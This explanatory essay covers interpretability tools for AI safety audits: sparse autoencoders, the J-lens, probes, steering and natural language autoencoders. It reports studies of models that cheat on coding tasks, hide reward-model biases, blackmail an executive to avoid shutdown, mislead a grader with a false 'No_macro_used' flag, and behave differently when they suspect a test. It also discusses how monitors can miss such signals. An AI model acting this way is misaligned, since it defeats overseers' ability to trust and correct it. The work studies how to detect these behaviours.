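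In *Decomposing The Dark Matter of Sparse Autoencoders*, Engels, Smith and Tegmark (2024) split the error of released SAEs into the part that a fixed matrix can predict from x and the part that it can't. The matrix predicted between 15 and 72 percent of the variance in the error. In the middle layers of Gemma 2, wider dictionaries reduced the predictable part, but the other part, which they call nonlinear error, stayed about the same size. Massive activations at the first token can't be responsible for these results, because they skipped the first 200 tokens of every text.

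They suspect that this nonlinear error is not made up of linear features the SAE has yet to learn. A new SAE trained on it missed 59 percent of its variance, compared with 54 percent for one trained on the predictable part, and its features were about five percentage points less interpretable. A slower but more accurate way of choosing feature activations left the nonlinear error almost unchanged. The differences are small, but each result fits their suspicion.

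However, an SAE can leave nonlinear error even when the stream's structure is linear, because the SAE is itself nonlinear. Suppose a linear feature has strengths between 0 and 1, and the SAE drops values below 0.3. The error equals the strength below 0.3 and is zero above it, so no matrix can predict it exactly. Linear structure can also be too dense for an SAE. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) shows that if variation is spread evenly over n dimensions, a TopK SAE with k active features captures at most about k log(n)/n of it. With 64 active features and 4,096 dimensions, that is about 13 percent.

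Nonlinear structure does not have to cause reconstruction error either. If a model arranges the days of the week in a circle, four features along the positive and negative axes of the circle's plane can rebuild it exactly. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* also warns that curvature alone does not establish a lasting reconstruction error. Researchers still do not agree on why some error persists as dictionaries grow.

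*Do Sparse Autoencoders Capture Concept Manifolds?* (Bhalla, Fel and colleagues, 2026) found curved arrangements of this kind in Llama 3.1 8B for days, ages, temperatures and colours. Moving an activation gradually from "Wednesday" to "Thursday" changed the model's output smoothly. The SAEs tended to break these curves into overlapping pieces, with several features covering some stretches redundantly. Different runs could divide the same curve differently, which might explain some of the disagreement that remains after the bypass. Delisle and Tan cite a finding by Gerasimov and colleagues that the subspaces spanned by unstable features largely recur even when the individual features don't. This is equally consistent with curved structure and dense linear structure.

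To separate these explanations, researchers could remove PC1 and add a channel to the SAE that copies a limited number of directions with no sparsity constraint. If most of the remaining error disappeared, that part was dense but linear. They should also train the same SAE on artificial activations built entirely from linear features with realistic frequencies and strengths. Any nonlinear error there would come from the SAE, so only nonlinear error beyond that amount in the real model would need another explanation.

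To make a strong case for nonlinear structure, researchers would then need to show that a curved description predicts the excess on new text better than a linear one with the same number of parameters. Bhalla and colleagues offer a way to find candidates by searching for groups of features that tend to be active together or exclude one another. Researchers would also have to show that the model uses the curve, by moving only the unexplained part of an activation along it. If the output changed smoothly along the curve but not along a straight line of the same length, the SAE would be missing structure that the model uses and that no single direction can describe.

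## What can a safety audit conclude from decomposed activations?

One clear sign of a hidden goal or an unspoken belief can be enough for an auditor, who doesn't have to explain everything in the residual stream. Several tools have revealed such signs while missing most of a model's activity. The best-documented cases are in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, in which Gurnee and colleagues used the J-lens to audit Anthropic's own models.

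### Models trained to misbehave

One of their test cases was a model that MacDiarmid and colleagues had taught to cheat on coding tasks. It first learned ways to cheat from invented documents. Reinforcement learning on coding tasks then led it to cheat often and to misbehave more broadly. Finally, safety training fixed its behaviour in ordinary chat but not in agentic coding work.

Gurnee and colleagues compared these three stages with a baseline on 40 ordinary coding prompts. They made every response begin with "I" and counted how often words such as "fake", "trick" and "secretly" appeared in the J-lens's top ten at that token. All three later stages had many such words, and the baseline had essentially none.

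But the words were already common after the document stage, before any reinforcement learning. They may partly reflect how much the model had read about cheating, rather than an intention to cheat. On prompts unrelated to coding, the lens showed nothing at any stage, which Gurnee and colleagues consider consistent with the model being misaligned only on code. Yet they describe the model as broadly misaligned before its safety training, so the lens may have missed something at that stage.

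Their other test case was a model from an audit exercise that Marks and colleagues ran in 2025. The model had learned that the automated graders used in its training favour certain things, such as chocolate in recipes, and it catered to these biases while hiding this from users. The J-lens listed "reward" and "bias" among its top 25 words at the start of responses to all three kinds of prompt tested, including prompts unrelated to the biases. The J-lens found neither word in a baseline model, and the logit lens found neither in the misaligned one.

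The researchers knew which two words to count because they already knew the hidden goal. An auditor without that knowledge would have to pick them out of a list of mostly words like "assistant" and "chat", and even then would not know about the chocolate.

### A model that suspects a test

Behavioural audits are less informative if a model behaves well only because it suspects a test. In one scenario, Claude Sonnet 4.5 works as an email assistant and discovers that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. As the model read the emails about the affair, the J-lens showed "leverage" and "scandal". It also showed "fake" and "fictional" early in the prompt.

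To find out whether this suspicion affected the model's behaviour, Gurnee and colleagues removed the J-lens directions for 28 words and fragments, including "fictional", "scenario" and "testing", from the middle layers at every token. They ran six versions of the scenario 30 times each. With the directions removed, the model called the situation a test in 3 percent of runs, down from 71 percent, and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 runs, up from 0.

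The fall to 3 percent is weak evidence about what the model believed. J-lens directions are constructed to make the model more likely to produce particular words, so removing them could stop it from writing "scenario" even if it still suspected one. The change in blackmail is harder to explain that way, but the researchers report no control in which they removed 28 unrelated directions, so general damage to the model could account for some of the change. Any damage can't have been severe, because in most runs the model still refused and gave ethical reasons.

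Another of their experiments has a better control. They trained Claude Haiku 4.5 to write short reflections on ethical principles when a user interrupted its work to ask for one. The tests never asked for reflections, but the model's dishonesty score on a benchmark about fabricated software bugs still fell from 0.25 to 0.07. Removing the directions for 176 words related to ethics and reflection raised it back to 0.22. The same removal left the original model at 0.25, so the removal doesn't by itself increase dishonesty on this benchmark. On a second benchmark, about hidden instructions to deceive users, removing such directions raised the trained model's score from 0.05 to 0.23 but also raised the original's from 0.38 to 0.48, so some of the effect there was not specific to the training.

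Gurnee and colleagues also used the J-lens to score evaluation awareness automatically. The score is the average log-probability of "fictional" and "simulation" minus the average for 100 unrelated words. They compared it with a natural language autoencoder, a tool that describes activations in sentences, at the start of about 94,000 responses by Claude Opus 4.6. The autoencoder flagged 198 of these as showing unspoken awareness. In a sample, a flagged response had a higher J-lens score than an unflagged one about 85 percent of the time.

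The score is too inaccurate to raise alarms about something so rare. If the scores of both groups followed bell curves of equal width, a threshold that caught two thirds of the flagged responses would also catch about 15 percent of the others, producing roughly 130 matches and 14,000 false alarms. The score works better for comparing whole sets of transcripts. When researchers rewrote test prompts to look more like real use, the average score fell on all 11 sets of evaluations, and the fall was statistically significant on eight.

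### Tools compared on the same audit

Published results differ on how much such tools add to ordinary questioning. In the 2025 exercise, three teams with access to the model's weights and training data discovered the hidden goal, and a fourth team that could only talk to the model did not. Because the successful teams had the training data, it is hard to tell how much interpretability contributed. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, gave the same model to AI investigators. Those with a natural language autoencoder found the cause of its misbehaviour more often than the baselines, and could do so without the training data.

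Sheshadri and colleagues tested an AI investigator on AuditBench, a set of 56 models with hidden behaviours. They found that tools for reading activations sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only prompt the model.

In a smaller comparison, Gurnee and colleagues gave an investigator either the J-lens, a sparse autoencoder or a natural language autoencoder. The investigator judged 18 claims about what Opus 4.6 was representing in six transcripts, and a language model scored each judgment from 0 to 10. The J-lens did slightly better than the sparse autoencoder on four claims and worse on one. It matched the natural language autoencoder on four transcripts but scored 4.5 against 10.0 and 6.0 against 9.9 on the other two. The correct answers came from earlier findings made with the natural language autoencoder, which gave that tool an advantage.

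### How each method can go wrong

Each method relies on a particular kind of linearity, and an auditor can test for the error that its failure is most likely to cause:

| Method | What has to be linear | Main threat | Likelier error | Check |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logit lens | Directions keep their meaning up to the output | Directions turn with depth | Missed signal | Compare with the J-lens, then remove the word's direction |
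| Direct logit attribution | The sum of writes, with a fixed divisor | The divisor changes, or later blocks cancel the write | False credit | Subtract the write and normalize again; feed the component unrelated text |
| Probe | One direction separates two kinds of text at one layer | The training texts also differ in some other way | False signal | Test on new kinds of text, then remove the direction |
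| Steering vector | The response, over the strengths used | Normalization, MLP thresholds and cancellation | Missed signal when weak, false signal when strong | Try several strengths, both signs and a matched control |
| Sparse dictionary | Activations are sums of a few features | Unexplained error and massive activations | Missed signal | Set PC1 aside, retrain from another seed and probe the error |
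| Attribution graph | Influences, with attention and divisors frozen | Causes lie in the frozen parts or error nodes | Missed signal | Change features in the original model |

Which error is more likely with direct logit attribution depends on how an auditor uses it. When used to rank components, it tends to give false credit, as the large errors for GPT-2 Small's attention heads showed. It will also miss a component that acts only through later blocks.

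Dictionaries can produce false signals too, because massive activations distort the ranking of features and because a feature's label can be wrong. Gurnee and colleagues describe a feature in Claude that is most active on technical passages, such as those about neutron capture or the Hubble constant. A researcher who looked only at those passages might label it "technical exposition". But the J-lens readout of the feature's direction was "fake", "fraud" and "suspicious", and the feature is also active on the blackmail scenario. With the feature suppressed there, the model called the scenario a test in 10 of 50 runs, down from 28. The dictionary and the J-lens, which have different weaknesses, gave consistent results here, and the intervention supported that interpretation.

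An auditor using attribution graphs can easily dismiss a real influence as too small. Gurnee and colleagues built one of these graphs from J-lens vectors for the calculation (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The link from "doubled" to 42 was fairly weak, but when they replaced "doubled" with "tripled" inside the model, its answer changed from 49 to 70, which is correct for tripling. Most of the influence on the output in these graphs passes through unlabeled remainder nodes.

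### Probes

The simplest probe is a direction u, the difference between the average residual streams for two kinds of text, such as deceptive and honest, scaled to length 1. The probe's score for a new activation h is u · h. If the deceptive training examples are also more formal, the probe may detect formality instead of deception. Testing it on casual deception and formal honesty would reveal this. Removing u from the activations then tests whether the model uses this direction.

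The choice of layer matters because a concept's direction changes across layers. In Henry's measurements, a concept stood out in an average of 2.2 separate stretches of layers per model, and no single stretch accounted for the whole signal. Directions changed so much within a stretch that a probe trained at its first layer would register, on average, only about 29 percent of the gap between the two kinds of text at its last layer. They changed less between the end of a stretch and the next layer, with an average cosine of 0.83 where a next layer existed. An auditor should train separate probes at several depths, since failing to find a concept at one layer is little evidence that it is absent at others.

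The residual stream's growth affects how an auditor can compare scores across layers. At GPT-2 XL's rate of growth, the stream is about 55 percent longer after ten layers, so the same threshold is easier to cross. Dividing the score by the length of h gives a cosine, which corresponds more closely to the next block's normalized input.

Sink tokens cause a worse problem. In LLaMA2-7B, the two largest massive activations give the stream a norm of about 3,000 at the first token, compared with roughly 20 at an ordinary one. A probe whose direction has a cosine of only 0.01 with the stream at the first token would score 30 there, more than any ordinary token could. If the auditor takes the highest score in each text, the probe will raise an alarm on every prompt. Dividing by the stream's norm reduces the score to 0.01. The auditor can also exclude sink tokens, but should identify them by norm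 rather than position, since in some models, such as Qwen-2.5-7B, the first token isn't the only one with massive activations.

Excluding early tokens isn't always necessary. When Gurnee and colleagues fitted the J-lens without the first several tokens, the result didn't meaningfully change. The J-lens uses an average derivative, which measures how the output responds to small changes, so a huge activation doesn't automatically dominate it as it does a squared error.

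### Steering vectors

A steering vector may work only near a particular layer. To change one intermediate result in the sum (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Gurnee and colleagues made steering vectors by subtracting the average activation for the true value from the average for another value. In Claude Opus 4.5, adding the vector for the first result, 21, changed the answer about 71 percent of the way through the layers, but had no effect earlier or later. The vector for the second result, 42, worked at about 79 percent. An auditor who tried either vector at a single layer could easily have concluded that the model doesn't use that number.

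Strength is the other choice. A vector of fixed length has less effect as the stream grows, so Fraser-Taliente and colleagues scale theirs to the stream at the token they edit:

h → h + α ‖h‖ v / ‖v‖

With this rule, α has the same geometric meaning at every layer. If v is perpendicular to h, it makes up α/√(1 + α²) of the normalized stream, and the original content shrinks to 1/√(1 + α²) of its former size. At α = 1, both are 0.71. Doubling α raises v's part only to 0.89 and cuts the rest to 0.45. Increasing α beyond 1 mostly removes the model's other information, so odd behaviour at such strengths is poor evidence that v represents anything.

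Leaving out sink tokens matters more when the vector is scaled to the local norm. A fixed vector barely moves the stream at a spike in LLaMA2-7B, but a scaled one with α = 0.5 would have a length of about 1,500 there and could weaken the attention sink. The model's behaviour might then change for reasons unrelated to the concept.

Even well-scaled steering can fail. When Fraser-Taliente and colleagues edited a single token to change a planned rhyme in Opus 4.6 from "rabbit" to "mouse", it worked about half the time, and some of the lines were odd. They suggest that the plan may be spread over several tokens or matter most at a different layer. Results were more consistent in another experiment, which used small strengths of +0.1 and −0.1 to steer Opus 4.6 towards "test" or towards "ordinary conversation". The J-lens score for evaluation awareness moved in the expected direction on all six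 sets of evaluations. This passes the sign-reversal test, but the score measures a readout rather than behaviour.

A random vector of the same length is a common control but a weak one, because in a stream with thousands of dimensions it is nearly perpendicular to the directions the model uses to represent concepts. When Henry removed concept directions, the separation between the two kinds of text fell by 66 percent on average. Removing random directions reduced it by 0.07 percent, which is about what chance predicts. Almost any direction along which real activations vary would have a larger effect than that. A vector for an unrelated concept, made in the same way from the same kind of text, is a fairer control.

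### Why absence is harder to establish

An intervention is run on the original model, with all its nonlinearities. If removing a direction changes the behaviour, the model depends on that direction on those prompts, even if the method that suggested it relied on a poor approximation. The intervention doesn't prove that the direction's label is right, but confirming a sufficiently specific prediction can come close. In the arithmetic example, replacing 42 with 63 made the model answer 70, which is 63 + 7. Replacing 21 with 63 made it answer 133, which is 63 × 2 + 7. A vector that only damaged the model, or pushed it towards saying "63", would not produce both answers.

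When an audit doesn't find a concept, the auditor has nothing to intervene on. The concept may be absent, but it could also be at another layer, lack a one-word name, or be in the part of the activation that the dictionary didn't reconstruct.

Suppose 10 percent of models have a hidden goal, and a tool raises an alarm on 60 percent of those and 5 percent of the others. After an alarm, the chance of a hidden goal is 57 percent. If the auditor then runs an intervention test that 80 percent of real findings and 10 percent of false ones pass, a pass raises the chance to 91 percent. If the tool raises no alarm, the chance falls from 10 percent to 4.5 percent. Running the same tool again would hardly lower the chance further, because the tool would probably miss the same goals. Auditors are least sure of the 60 percent figure, because they can measure it on planted goals, but a goal that arises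 in ordinary training may take a different form.

The comparison of AI investigators includes a false negative of this kind. An early version of Opus 4.6 replied in Russian to a distressed English message that mentioned vodka. The investigator with the J-lens found no Russian words in the readout before "vodka" and concluded that the model had no representation of the user as Russian until then. But Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that the model still replied in Russian when they changed "vodka" to "champagne". They later traced such replies to faulty training data, in which someone had translated the prompts into English but left the responses in their original languages.

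### Describing activations in sentences

The tool that led to that discovery, the natural language autoencoder, avoids a linear dictionary altogether. It consists of two copies of the model under study. The verbalizer receives an activation in place of a word's embedding and writes a few short paragraphs about it. The reconstructor reads only those paragraphs and tries to rebuild the activation. Training minimizes

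E ‖h − R(V(h))‖²

where V is the verbalizer, R the reconstructor, and h an activation scaled to length 1. Both copies first practise on summaries of the text that produced each activation, because otherwise the verbalizer writes nonsense. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbalizer for descriptions that the reconstructor can use. The finished versions explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance, up from 30 to 40 percent after the practice stage.

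Sentences can express relations that a list of words can't. In one test, Opus 4.6 had to give a random odd number, but a system prompt showed that even numbers would earn a reward. It usually gave an even number without mentioning the reward, but the descriptions of its activations did mention it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions, passed both versions through the reconstructor and steered the model with the difference between the two outputs. The model then gave odd numbers much more often than when it was steered with a random vector. During an audit of Claude Mythos Preview, the descriptions also helped explain why the model had used a forbidden macro in its code and then set a variable called "No_macro_used" to true. They described the variable as a way to mislead a grader, but the model's output never mentioned this.

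The descriptions also contain many false statements. One description, for a text about Korean historical records, named a source that the text never mentioned. Broad themes are more often right than names or quotations, and claims that recur at several nearby tokens are more reliable. Deleting a true claim usually hurts reconstruction more than deleting a false one, but the difference is too noisy for checking single claims. The rate of false claims didn't fall during training, and the descriptions became worse written. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues could measure these errors only for claims about the text. Auditors most want to check claims about what the model believes, but there are no known correct answers to compare those claims against.

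A hidden code between the two copies could let the reconstruction succeed while the descriptions misled human readers. Paraphrasing the descriptions or translating them into French reduced the score only slightly, so there is little sign of such a code. As with a sparse autoencoder, a few directions with high variance can dominate the reconstruction score, even when activations are scaled to length 1.

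Reading more tokens also makes an auditor more likely to encounter a false claim. To detect unspoken evaluation awareness, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues read descriptions of 50 random tokens per transcript and count the transcript as aware if any description mentions a test. If one description in a thousand mentioned a test by mistake, this rule would wrongly flag about 5 percent of transcripts, and an error rate of one in a hundred would raise that to about 40 percent. The real rate seems low, because the method flagged only 2 of 50 ordinary coding sessions, and both were about designing evaluations.

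Anthropic now runs monitors based on tools that translate activations into text. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) says Anthropic's interpretability team has shifted from trying to explain models completely to safety work that could produce results within 6 to 18 months. Google DeepMind's team described a similar change a year earlier in *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*. One of Lindsey's reasons is that written reasoning is becoming a less reliable guide to what models do. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's.

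Lindsey's team nevertheless says that the new tools are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence. Auditors can still use them to decide which behaviours and training data to investigate, as with the Russian replies. But as models write down less of their reasoning, auditors will have less text to check the tools' findings against.
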